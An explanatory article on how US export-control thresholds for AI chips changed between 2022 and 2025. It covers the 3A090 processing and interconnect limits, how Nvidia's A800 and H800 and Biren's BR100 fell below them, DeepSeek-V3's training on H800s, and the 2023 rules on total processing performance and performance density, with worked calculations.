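# How US export thresholds for AI chips changed from 2022 to 2025

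## What do chip export thresholds measure?

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most capable artificial intelligence chips to China. Exporters determine whether a chip needs a license by comparing its specifications with numerical limits. The US government has changed these limits several times, along with the specifications they cover.

### Licenses, entries and review standards

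The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip export rules. Its main tool is the Commerce Control List, a numbered catalogue of goods, software and technology. Each entry gives a technical description and the destinations for which an exporter needs a license. In October 2022, BIS added entry 3A090, for advanced computing chips, and entry 4A090, for computers and circuit boards that contain them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, told companies in a briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, that the controls depend on the chip's technical parameters and not on any definition of AI.

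A chip that reaches the threshold in 3A090 needs a license, which BIS may grant or refuse. The chance of approval depends on the review standard. Officials refuse by default under a presumption of denial, but decide each application on its merits under case-by-case review. In 2022, BIS chose a presumption of denial for most applications, which made the license requirement close to a ban in practice.

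The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change how it reviews license applications without changing the threshold. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the license requirement for exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but introduced case-by-case review for applications that met certain conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

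A chip below the threshold is still subject to some controls. Weaker chips fall under another entry, 3A991, which in 2022 required a license for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea but generally not to China. Separate rules cover military and other sensitive buyers. BIS can also impose a license requirement without publishing a rule, by sending a company a private "is informed" letter. A license exception, by contrast, lets exporters ship a controlled item without an individual license if they meet set conditions.

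### Four properties of a chip

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, can supply a number for each property that the thresholds have used.

**Arithmetic rate.** Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, so chipmakers advertise how many of these operations a chip can perform each second. This rate depends on the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less circuitry, so a chip can process more of them. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. The US tests therefore multiply the rate, in trillions, by the bit length. In a 2022 example from BIS, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

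Nvidia's two figures also include the speedup from a shortcut called sparsity. If half of a model's weights (the stored numbers that make up the model) are zeros in a regular pattern, the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. BIS counts dense figures, which exclude this speedup. For the H100, the dense figure is about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. This is an upper limit, because BIS uses the theoretical maximum with every unit working at once and assumes the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

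**Interconnect bandwidth** is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because large AI systems join many chips together. The figure adds both directions. The H100's main link, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes a second, half in each direction. The 2022 rule covers all of a chip's inputs and outputs, so the H100's connection to the rest of its server, at 128 gigabytes a second, also counts. Traffic between the chip and its working memory does not count, so a designer could speed up the memory without raising the interconnect figure.

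**Memory bandwidth.** A chip's working memory holds the model's weights while the chip calculates. Its capacity is how much data it can hold, and its bandwidth is how fast the chip can read or write that data. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of capacity and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, enough to read its entire memory about 42 times a second. Doubling only the capacity would make room for a larger model, but reading the entire memory would then take twice as long.

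Speeds like this come from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the processor in the same package. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists five stacks on an H100.

**Die area.** A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, according to the hardware news site Wccftech, or about the area of a square 2.9 centimeters on a side. Die area matters because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) worried that a larger number of small chips could together equal a restricted one. Halving a design halves its arithmetic rate but leaves its arithmetic rate per square millimeter unchanged. A limit on that ratio can therefore catch small chips that a limit on the total rate would miss.

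### Which work depends on which property

Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them using a large body of data. It can take weeks and occupy thousands of chips. Each chip works on a share of the problem, and the chips must keep combining their results before they can continue. Training therefore needs a high arithmetic rate and high interconnect bandwidth. According to Ma and Patterson, designers of training supercomputers cared much more about the bandwidth of the links than about their latency, the delay before a message arrives.

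A chip runs a trained language model in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chip keeps intermediate results for all the tokens so far in the key-value cache, which it reads to generate each new token.

Prefill and decode strain different parts of the chip because prefill reuses data more. During prefill of a thousand-token prompt, the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to all thousand tokens. During decode for a single user, it has to fetch the weight again for each token, which leaves the arithmetic units idle most of the time.

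A standard formula, the roofline model, puts this in numbers, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

attainable rate = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, *B* is its memory bandwidth, and *I* is the number of operations performed per byte moved from memory. The two limits meet where *I* equals *P* divided by *B*, which is about 295 operations per byte for the H100 with dense 16-bit arithmetic. Only a higher arithmetic rate speeds up work above this point, and only more memory bandwidth speeds up work below it. Prefill usually falls above this point and decode below it. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode in the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. Measurements in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) also show that arithmetic limits prefill and memory bandwidth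 limits decode.

The division between prefill and decode is a tendency, and operators can shift it. If a chip serves many users at once, it can use each weight it fetches for all of them. *SPAD* (2025) found that decode becomes more sensitive to arithmetic speed when batches are large. This effect is limited because the chip must still read a separate key-value cache for each user. Prefill varies too. Very short prompts, of 64 tokens or so, offer little reuse, and very long ones put more pressure on memory. Decode takes up most of the waiting time when prompts are short, and prefill does once they pass a certain length.

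Interconnect also matters in decode, since the largest models do not fit on one chip. Ma and Patterson argue that latency matters more than bandwidth in decode because the messages between chips are small and frequent. The 2022 interconnect limit covered only bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. A limit on arithmetic thus most directly affects training and prefill, and does not restrict memory bandwidth, which is most often what slows decode.

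### Tests with two limits

A threshold can combine two properties in either of two ways. An AND test applies only to chips that reach both limits. An OR test applies to chips that reach either one. Suppose that the limits are 100 units of arithmetic and 100 units of interconnect bandwidth, and that a company considers four designs:

| Design | Arithmetic | Interconnect | License under an AND test? | License under an OR test? |
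|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 150 | 90 | No | Yes |
| C | 90 | 150 | No | Yes |
| D | 90 | 90 | No | No |

The AND test covers only chips that reach both the arithmetic limit and the interconnect limit, while the OR test covers chips that reach at least one of them.

Under the AND test, a company that starts from design A can cut whichever property its customers will miss less, and the other then has no limit. A chip with 1,000 units of arithmetic and 90 of interconnect would pass. Under the OR test, the company has to cut both properties, and each cut makes the product less valuable. For the regulator, an AND test spares chips that are strong in only one respect, some of which may have little to do with large AI systems, but it also lets designers avoid the restriction by reducing a single number.

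BIS used both AND and OR tests in 2022. Entry 3A090 covered chips that reached thresholds for both processing and interconnect bandwidth, while the lower entry 3A991 covered any chip with at least 8 trillion operations a second or 150 gigabytes a second of interconnect bandwidth. The main test of 2023 combined the two forms. It covered chips with high processing performance, and chips with lower processing performance if they also had high performance per unit of area. The 2026 policy is in effect an OR test, because a chip that reaches either the processing limit or the memory bandwidth limit faces a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review.

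### One chip or a whole machine

All of these tests judge a single chip. The older US measure for computers, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), adds up the processors in a machine. It dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which put into US law a formula agreed among the 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group:

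APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

*R* is the peak rate at which each processor adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations a second. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors, which carry out one instruction on long rows of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Ten non-vector processors that each manage 10 trillion operations a second have an APP of 30, just over the limit of 29 in force when BIS wrote the first AI chip rule. Nine would have been under the limit. Under 3A090, a chip's score doesn't depend on how many a buyer orders.

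The overlap confused at least one company, which asked BIS which limit applied to exports to China. BIS answered in 2023 that the two measures apply to different goods. 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip, while APP depends on the aggregate performance of several, and a computer can exceed both limits. License applications for computers still have to state an APP figure, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026. BIS also controls items for supercomputers in China that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet.

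APP also measures a different kind of arithmetic, on 64-bit numbers, and a processor that cannot do it scores zero. In 2006 BIS wanted to single out machines for scientific and military calculation, and it regarded operations on shorter numbers as a distortion because cheap processors already performed them for multimedia. AI work relies heavily on these shorter numbers, so a chip could be excellent for AI and have an APP of zero.

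In that earlier review, BIS also noted that people had been proposing formulas since 1999 that included memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both. The agency rejected them because every alternative raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Sixteen years after the review, BIS made interconnect bandwidth one of the two limits in 3A090.

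## What did the October 2022 rule test, and how did the A800 and H800 pass it?

The paired limits on processing and interconnect first appeared in private letters. On August 26, 2022, six weeks before BIS released its rule, the US government told Nvidia the company needed a license to export the A100, then its main data-center chip, or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia.

### The August letters

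Mejia's *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduces the securities filing in which Nvidia disclosed the order. The order covered servers that contain the two chips, technology for developing or supporting them, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip communication. The government said it was concerned that Chinese or Russian military users might obtain the products. The order put at risk all of the sales to China that Nvidia had expected that quarter, about $400 million.

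The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced the order to the "is informed" power in section 744.21 of the export regulations, which concerns military users. It noted that BIS rarely sends such letters. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, received a similar notice. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reports that AMD had to stop shipping its MI250 to China but could keep selling the older MI100.

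The order to Nvidia took effect at once, and the company warned that the restrictions might delay the H100. Within days the government made exceptions. SiliconANGLE's *US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and Russia* (2022) describes a second filing, dated September 1, in which Nvidia said it had permission for the exports needed to finish developing the H100. Nvidia could also keep filling orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility for another year.

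The letters bound only the companies that received them. Computer makers that built servers around the same chips had not received one and asked BIS whether the restrictions applied to them. Kendler would not confirm that any letters existed, but said the October rule now applied. Its chip provisions took effect on October 21, which gave these companies two weeks to ship servers to China without a license.

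### The published test

Under entry 3A090, a chip needed a license for China if it reached both of these limits:

- an interconnect bandwidth, which the rule calls a transfer rate, of 600 gigabytes a second or more;
- a bit length multiplied by trillions of operations per second (TOPS) of 4,800 or more.

The second quantity had no short name in 2022, and people in the industry called it "bits × TOPS". BIS introduced the name total processing performance (TPP) a year later. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, considers the two measures nearly identical, except that the later version includes more instructions for exporters.

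BIS wrote the processing limit in four clauses so that designers could not avoid it by using an unusual circuit. The first covers circuits that execute instructions, such as graphics processors. The second covers fixed arithmetic circuits, such as arrays of multipliers. The third covers analog circuits, which are scored as if they worked on 8-bit numbers because they have no bit length. The fourth covers chips that combine several kinds, whose scores are added together.

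The A100 shows how the calculation works. Hinsche (2020), in *A100 Performance*, a set of Nvidia slides, lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 624 trillion with sparsity, and 600 gigabytes a second over NVLink. BIS uses the dense figure:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 thus exceeds the processing limit by 4 percent, and its main link alone meets the transfer limit exactly. At 8 bits, its dense rate doubles to 624 trillion operations a second, which again gives a score of 4,992. At 64 bits, the length used in scientific calculation, it performs 19.5 trillion operations a second and scores 1,248. The rule uses the highest score, so exporting the A100 requires a license.

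BIS appears to have based the published test on the A100, which was then two years old. The fit is too close to be a likely coincidence, and Nvidia had already described the limits in the August letter as roughly equivalent to that chip.

### What counts as an operation?

The regulation did not fully define some of the inputs to this calculation, though the arithmetic looks simple with the figures in the A100's brochure. Before BIS's public briefing, someone asked for a technical contact who could clarify the new definitions and the undefined terms. Kendler told companies to submit their questions as comments on the rule.

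One difficulty was how to count an "operation". A chip usually multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total in one step, which chipmakers count as two operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security required exporters to break matrix calculations down into operations on single numbers, including integer, floating-point and bitwise operations, but did not state whether a combined multiplication and addition counts as one operation or two. If it counts as one, the A100 scores 2,496 and needs no license.

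The rule presumed that a chip's performance was the highest figure its manufacturer advertised. This settled how to count operations for Nvidia, whose brochures count each multiply-accumulate as two, but it helped less with a designer that counted differently. The semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis noted in *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* that the Chinese company Biren did not define TOPS in the same way as the US government.

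Bit length raised a similar problem. The regulation assigned each operation the length of its longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits to avoid rounding errors. Read literally, the rule counts this as a 32-bit operation, which doubles the A100's score to 9,984. A chip with half the A100's speed would also have needed a license. BIS probably did not intend this, since in its own example 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second are just enough to reach 4,800.

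For fixed arithmetic circuits, BIS gave a formula that counts 2*N* − 1 operations each time a circuit updates an output from *N* inputs. Multiplying four numbers by four weights and adding the products takes four multiplications and three additions, or seven operations. The formula would give seven if only the four numbers counted as inputs, but the regulation also counts each stored weight, so *N* is 8 and the result is 15, about twice the actual number.

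The counting method could make a difference of a factor of two for companies designing a chip near the limit. It didn't matter for the A100 or H100, which clearly needed licenses under the usual method.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia needed to bring its chip below only one of the two limits. In November 2022, Chinese server makers began advertising a new chip, the A800, and Nvidia confirmed that it had designed the chip to meet the rules. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) compared a distributor's specifications with those of the A100 and found that the chip-to-chip data transfer rate had fallen from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 kept the A100's arithmetic speed. An analyst who reviewed the specifications for Lee called the A800 a repackaged A100.

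Nvidia also said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. This mattered because the regulation covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. If Nvidia had only switched off some links in software, a customer might have been able to switch them back on, and the chip would still have needed a license.

Nvidia later made the H800 by reducing the H100's links in the same way. The table uses dense 16-bit rates and counts only NVLink.

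| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits × TOPS | NVLink (GB/s) | NVLink gigabytes per trillion operations | License for China in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 1.92 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 1.28 | No |
| H100 | 990 | 15,840 | 900 | 0.91 | Yes |
| H800 | 990 | 15,840 | 400 | 0.40 | No |

The connection to the rest of the server adds 128 gigabytes a second to the H800, for a total of 528, and 64 to the A800, for a total of 464, both below the threshold of 600.

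The H800 had more than three times the processing score of the A100, yet Nvidia could sell it to China without the license that the A100 needed. A limit of 4,800 on processing alone would have restricted both the H800 and the A800. The interconnect limit did have some effect. As the fifth column shows, the H800 could exchange only about a fifth as much data with other chips per trillion operations as the A100, so its arithmetic units would sit idle more often in work that needs constant communication between chips.

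Nvidia could instead have cut the A100's arithmetic speed by 4 percent, to just under 300 trillion operations a second, which would have brought the score below 4,800 and left the links at full speed. That seems a smaller loss than a third of the interconnect bandwidth. Timing may explain the choice. Nvidia put the A800 into production in the third quarter, when it may have had only the letter's rough description to work from, and a chip 4 percent slower than the A100 could still have counted as roughly equivalent. Slowing the links would also work for the H100, which would otherwise have had to lose 70 percent of its arithmetic speed to pass.

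Nvidia reported in its *Earnings Call Transcript* for the quarter that ended in October 2022 that sales of alternative products in China had largely offset the revenue it lost to the restrictions. In its *2023 Annual Report*, the company described the A800 as outside the license requirement, but warned that Chinese customers might not want the alternatives and that it could be left with unsold stock.

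### Biren lowers a transfer rate

The limits also applied to chips that Chinese companies designed themselves. Most of these companies depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips with American tools and software. Under what BIS calls a foreign direct product rule, chips made abroad with such technology fall under US export law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the October rule extended this to foreign-made chips that meet the 3A090 description. TSMC would therefore need a US license to make a chip above both limits for a Chinese customer.

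Biren, a start-up in Shanghai, had presented such a chip that summer. Its BR100 combined two dies in one package and performed 2,048 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a score of 16,384, slightly above the H100's. TechInsights' *Biren GPGPU Aims for the Clouds* found the BR100's speed at 8 and 16 bits about equal to the H100's.

The transfer rate was more favorable for Biren. The BR100 had eight links to other chips at 64 gigabytes a second each, and a connection to the server at 128:

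8 × 64 + 128 = 640

After the rule came out, Biren changed the published specifications to seven links, as SemiAnalysis reported:

7 × 64 + 128 = 576

Losing one link cut the BR100's transfer rate from 40 gigabytes a second above the limit to 24 below it, without changing the chip's computing speed. In late October, Bloomberg (2022) reported that Biren and TSMC had reviewed the designs and concluded that the rule did not cover them. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein also placed the chip just below the threshold, which fits the reduced transfer rate but not the original one.

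TSMC stopped supplying Biren anyway. The South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had suspended the work without having decided whether Biren's products met the threshold. By early November, Biren was redesigning its chips in the hope that TSMC would resume supply, according to a Financial Times report summarized by TechNode (2022). An engineer at Biren told the Financial Times that there were several ways to calculate the transfer rate. Alibaba's chip unit was studying changes to one of its own chips, which a source expected to take months and cost more than $10 million.

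The engineer had a point, because the result depended on what counted as one chip. Inside the BR100, the two dies exchange 896 gigabytes a second. If the whole package is the integrated circuit, this traffic is internal and doesn't count, so the total transfer rate is 576 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. If each die is an integrated circuit, the traffic counts toward the limit. Each die would then have a transfer rate well above 600 and a processing score of 8,192, and TSMC would need a license to supply even one.

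SemiAnalysis considered the rule unclear on this point, but according to CSET, US export regulations define an integrated circuit broadly, and exporters have had to add up the parts at the highest level of assembly since October 2022. Under that reading, a company can't avoid the rule by splitting a powerful processor into several weak dies. The same reading helps Biren on the transfer rate, however, because the fastest connection in the product counts as internal.

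SemiAnalysis raised two further objections about enforcement: Biren had calculated its processing figure at an assumed clock speed, which is easy to change, and the US government had no way to confirm that Biren had disabled the eighth link. The newsletter also feared that TSMC could ship whole wafers to China for local companies to cut and package, and it found no guidance on such shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security had, however, included a note under which a wafer with a known function is assessed by the same parameters as a finished chip. The note did not cover links that the designer planned to disable later.

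Nvidia designed the A800, judged that it passed and sold it. Biren's case differed mainly because it had to persuade its manufacturer, TSMC, that its chip passed. TSMC would answer to the US government for a mistake and earned little from the disputed business, so an unclear rule could lead it to refuse to make a chip that might have passed. Bernstein estimated that the new controls would cost TSMC 0.4 percent of its 2023 revenue.

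### The case for pairing the limits

BIS applied the rule to chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links because large training runs need both, while many other products need only one. Kendler described the measures as narrow in scope, with the least possible effect on ordinary trade.

Network switches, for example, move a lot of data but do little arithmetic. Gaming cards are the opposite. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released the same month as the rule, scores more than 4,800 because drawing realistic scenes takes a lot of calculation, but it has no NVLink and communicates only through its server or PC connection. The AND test covered neither kind of product, while an OR test with the same numbers would have covered both. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank quoted in *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022), similarly described the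 ban as an attempt to reach only the chips built for large data centers.

The test worked in that it excluded ordinary electronics. Bernstein predicted only a small loss for TSMC, which suggests that the test covered few products.

The other half of the argument was that a chip below the interconnect limit would be poorly suited to large training runs. Wayne Lam of CCS Insight initially agreed, telling Lee that the A800's slower links were a clear downgrade for a data center where thousands of chips work together. However, Fortune (2024) reported that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou trained its video generator Kling on chips such as the A800, so the slower links did not prevent it from training the model. Kuaishou's reported difficulty was that it then lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone and had to limit access to Kling.

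Part of the problem was that BIS set the interconnect limit at the A100's own rate of 600 gigabytes a second, so a chip could keep two thirds of the A100's NVLink speed and pass comfortably. A gaming card needs only about a tenth of the limit. BIS could have set it far lower and still exempted gaming cards, and Nvidia would then have had to degrade its chips much more to sell them. Network switches would also have stayed outside the rule because their computing performance is low.

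A lower interconnect limit would still have left arithmetic speed uncapped for chips below it, so each new generation could have been faster than the last. The H800 already had three times the A800's performance score with the same NVLink rate. BIS dropped the interconnect limit in October 2023, and NVIDIA told its investors that the new rule covered both chips.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The most detailed public account of a large training run on the reduced chips comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In December 2024, it released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that performed about as well on a range of benchmarks as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models of the time. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or a little under two months on that cluster.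 Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, this comes to $5.576 million. The figure became famous, but it covers only the final training run, not DeepSeek's earlier research or its experiments with designs and data.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company on its hardware, reports that training took about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing by the pre-training time gives an average of about 386 trillion operations a second for each chip, or 39 percent of the H800's dense 16-bit peak. Even with slow links, the H800s averaged more than the restricted A100's theoretical 16-bit maximum of 312 trillion. DeepSeek did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which made the higher rate easier to reach, but the comparison still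 shows how much computing power the 2022 test let through.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, most of them divided among many small networks called experts. It uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces computation. But the experts are on different chips, so in each mixture-of-experts layer the system has to send every token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek found that this communication would take about as long as the computation.

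Its main solution was to calculate and communicate at the same time. Suppose a step needs 6 milliseconds of arithmetic and each chip has to send a gigabyte of data. An H100 sends 450 gigabytes a second in one direction, so sending the data takes 2.2 milliseconds. An H800 sends 200, so it takes 5. If the chips calculate first and communicate afterwards, the step takes 8.2 milliseconds on the H100 and 11 on the H800. If they communicate during the calculation, it takes 6 milliseconds on both. The slower link adds time only when sending takes longer than calculating.

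DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, divides the training data into small batches and gives each chip two to alternate between, so that the chip calculates with one while the other's data is in transit. According to DeepSeek-AI, nearly all of the communication between experts took place during calculation as a result.

The company also reduced the traffic by limiting each token to experts on at most four machines and sending tokens out as 8-bit numbers, half the size of the usual 16-bit ones. It wrote its own low-level programs to keep the links busy. The slow links did not hold up the training, but these programs occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, so about 15 percent of the units moved data when they could have been calculating.

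Zhao and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's reduced NVLink, at 400 gigabytes a second, made it inefficient. Companies often use this method to train large models. It splits each matrix multiplication across several chips, which exchange partial results in every layer. Without it, the team had to save memory elsewhere to make the model fit. They also gave each eight-chip machine eight network cards, at 50 gigabytes a second each, to make up for the slower links inside.

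DeepSeek-V3 is strong evidence that a transfer limit of 600 gigabytes a second could not keep a capable Chinese company from training a competitive model, but weaker evidence that the limit did not slow training. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so its results don't show how much speed it lost. Its engineers adapted the model, the schedule and the low-level software to the hardware. A company with less skill, or one committed to a design that depends on tensor parallelism, might have lost more.

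Much of this engineering also had little to do with US policy. The export limit slowed communication inside each machine, but the slowest links in DeepSeek's system were between machines. Those links used InfiniBand, a network technology for data centers, which carried 50 gigabytes a second in each direction per card, a quarter of what the H800's reduced NVLink could carry. A cluster of H100s also relies on a slower network between machines, so its operators have the same reason to hide the delay.

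Faster links would still have helped DeepSeek, especially for running the model after training. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast their system could generate text if communication were the only constraint. Each layer sends 32 tokens to nine experts and collects the results, which takes about 121 microseconds over InfiniBand. The system does this twice in each of the model's 61 layers, for two overlapping batches, so one token takes 14.8 milliseconds and the limit is about 67 tokens a second. On Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72, a machine that joins 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second.

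The comparison is theoretical, as its authors acknowledge, and it leaves out latency, which Ma and Patterson consider more important than bandwidth in decode. It also doesn't measure what DeepSeek lost by using H800s, since an H100 cluster of the same age would also have relied on InfiniBand between its machines. It suggests that a fixed interconnect limit becomes more severe as chips improve. The A800 had a third less NVLink bandwidth than the A100, and the H800 had less than half as much as the H100. A chip from the GB200 machine would need its bandwidth cut by more than two thirds to pass the 2022 test. BIS had removed that limit by the time such chips reached customers, and it did not restrict interconnect bandwidth again until April 2025.

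## Why did the October 2023 rule replace interconnect bandwidth with performance density?

On October 17, 2023, BIS released a revised rule that extended the license requirement to the A800 and H800. The agency kept the processing limit of 4,800, removed the interconnect limit and added a measure called performance density, which divides a chip's processing score by the area of its silicon. The revision took effect a month later.

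### Two ways around the 2022 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. CSET connects the change to Nvidia, which had legally designed the A800 and H800 for China around the interconnect limit. Both chips exceed the processing limit, so removing the interconnect limit was enough to restrict them.

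The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each stayed under a limit based on processing performance alone. If Nvidia divided the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a processing performance score of only 1,664 but the same performance density as the original. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a BIS press release from the same day, describes the density limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

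A lower processing limit would also have covered chips split into smaller pieces. CSET suggests that BIS rejected this option because a limit of 1,600 on its own would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and gaming chips, which the agency did not want to control. Performance density separates older chips from newer ones. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 2,000. Its die measures 815 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.5 per square millimeter. A third of an A100 would have a lower score but a density of 6.0.

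CSET describes performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more computing power into the same area and usually use less energy per calculation, which lowers the cost of training a large model. A company could match a cluster of A100s with a larger number of V100s, but it would pay more for electricity, space and networking.

The interconnect limit had also kept gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 out of 3A090. Without that limit, BIS needed another way to exempt such products, so it based the exemption on whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centers.

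### Calculating the two numbers

The revised entry replaces "bits × TOPS" with total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 follows chipmakers' practice of counting each one as two operations, so twice the MacTOPS figure normally matches the rate on a chip's data sheet.

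This settled what counts as an operation, a question several commenters had raised. BIS considered writing a manual for exporters but instead simplified the formula, working with an advisory committee from industry and government.

BIS also changed the definition of bit length, which is now the length of the longest input to the multiplication. The running total no longer matters, so a 32-bit total can't double the A100's score. The chip performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the new formula gives:

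2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

If the two inputs differ in length, the rule uses the longer one. Some AI systems store weights as 4-bit numbers to save memory, then multiply them by 16-bit numbers. If a chip does this multiplication directly, the rule treats it as a 16-bit operation.

As in 2022, exporters use performance figures for dense computation, add them up across all the processing units on the chip, and take the highest score for any bit length. One formula replaces the four clauses of 2022, but it applies only to chips with at least one digital processing unit. A purely analog AI chip, which the 2022 rule covered, therefore appears to fall outside the new entry.

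The second number is:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies that use non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up from the surface, often as a thin fin, instead of lying flat. This gives better control over the current in less space. Manufacturers typically use non-planar transistors in processes of 16 nanometers or below, according to CSET. Excluding planar dies stops a designer from lowering the performance density by adding cheap planar silicon to the package.

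The definition still left unclear what to measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) told exporters to count the whole area of each logic die, including any memory circuits on it. High-bandwidth memory does not count because its stacks are memory, not logic. If logic dies are stacked, the area of every level counts.

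Suppose a package contains two 400-square-millimeter logic dies with non-planar transistors, a 200-square-millimeter input/output die with planar transistors, and four 110-square-millimeter memory stacks. The silicon covers 1,440 square millimeters in total, but only the two logic dies count toward the applicable die area, which is 800 square millimeters. If the chip has a TPP of 2,300, its performance density is 2.9. If all the silicon counted, it would be 1.6.

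### Four regions

Entry 3A090 now has two tiers, each with two alternative tests. The last column shows how BIS treats a data-center chip that a company wants to export to China.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
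| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notification, after which BIS may require a license |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notification, after which BIS may require a license |

The regions covered by b.1 and b.2 overlap. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 4 meets both. Paragraph b.2 has no upper limit on TPP, but a chip that reaches 4,800 falls under the stricter a.1.

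Regulators seem to have used the A100 as the reference point again. Its die measures 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 6.04, just above the limit of 5.92. So paragraph a.2 covers chips that are at least about as dense as the A100 and have at least a third of its processing performance.

### How much silicon takes a chip outside the limits?

A designer can lower a chip's density by reducing its TPP or by increasing its area. For a given TPP, the area needed to get below a density limit is:

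area > TPP ÷ density limit

A data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 must have a performance density below 3.2 to avoid a.2 and b.2, which requires a die area of at least about 750 square millimeters (2,400 ÷ 3.2). At a TPP of 2,400, b.1 also applies, so the density must be below 1.6 and the minimum area doubles to 1,500 square millimeters. For a chip just under 4,800, the minimum is about 3,000 square millimeters (4,800 ÷ 1.6). Below a TPP of 1,600, none of the four tests applies, whatever the area.

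| TPP | Area for the lower tier (mm²) | Area to leave 3A090 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,600 | Not applicable | Any |
| 1,600 | Over 270 | Over 500 |
| Just under 2,400 | Over 405 | Over 750 |
| 2,400 | Over 405 | Over 1,500 |
| Just under 4,800 | Over 811 | Over 3,000 |

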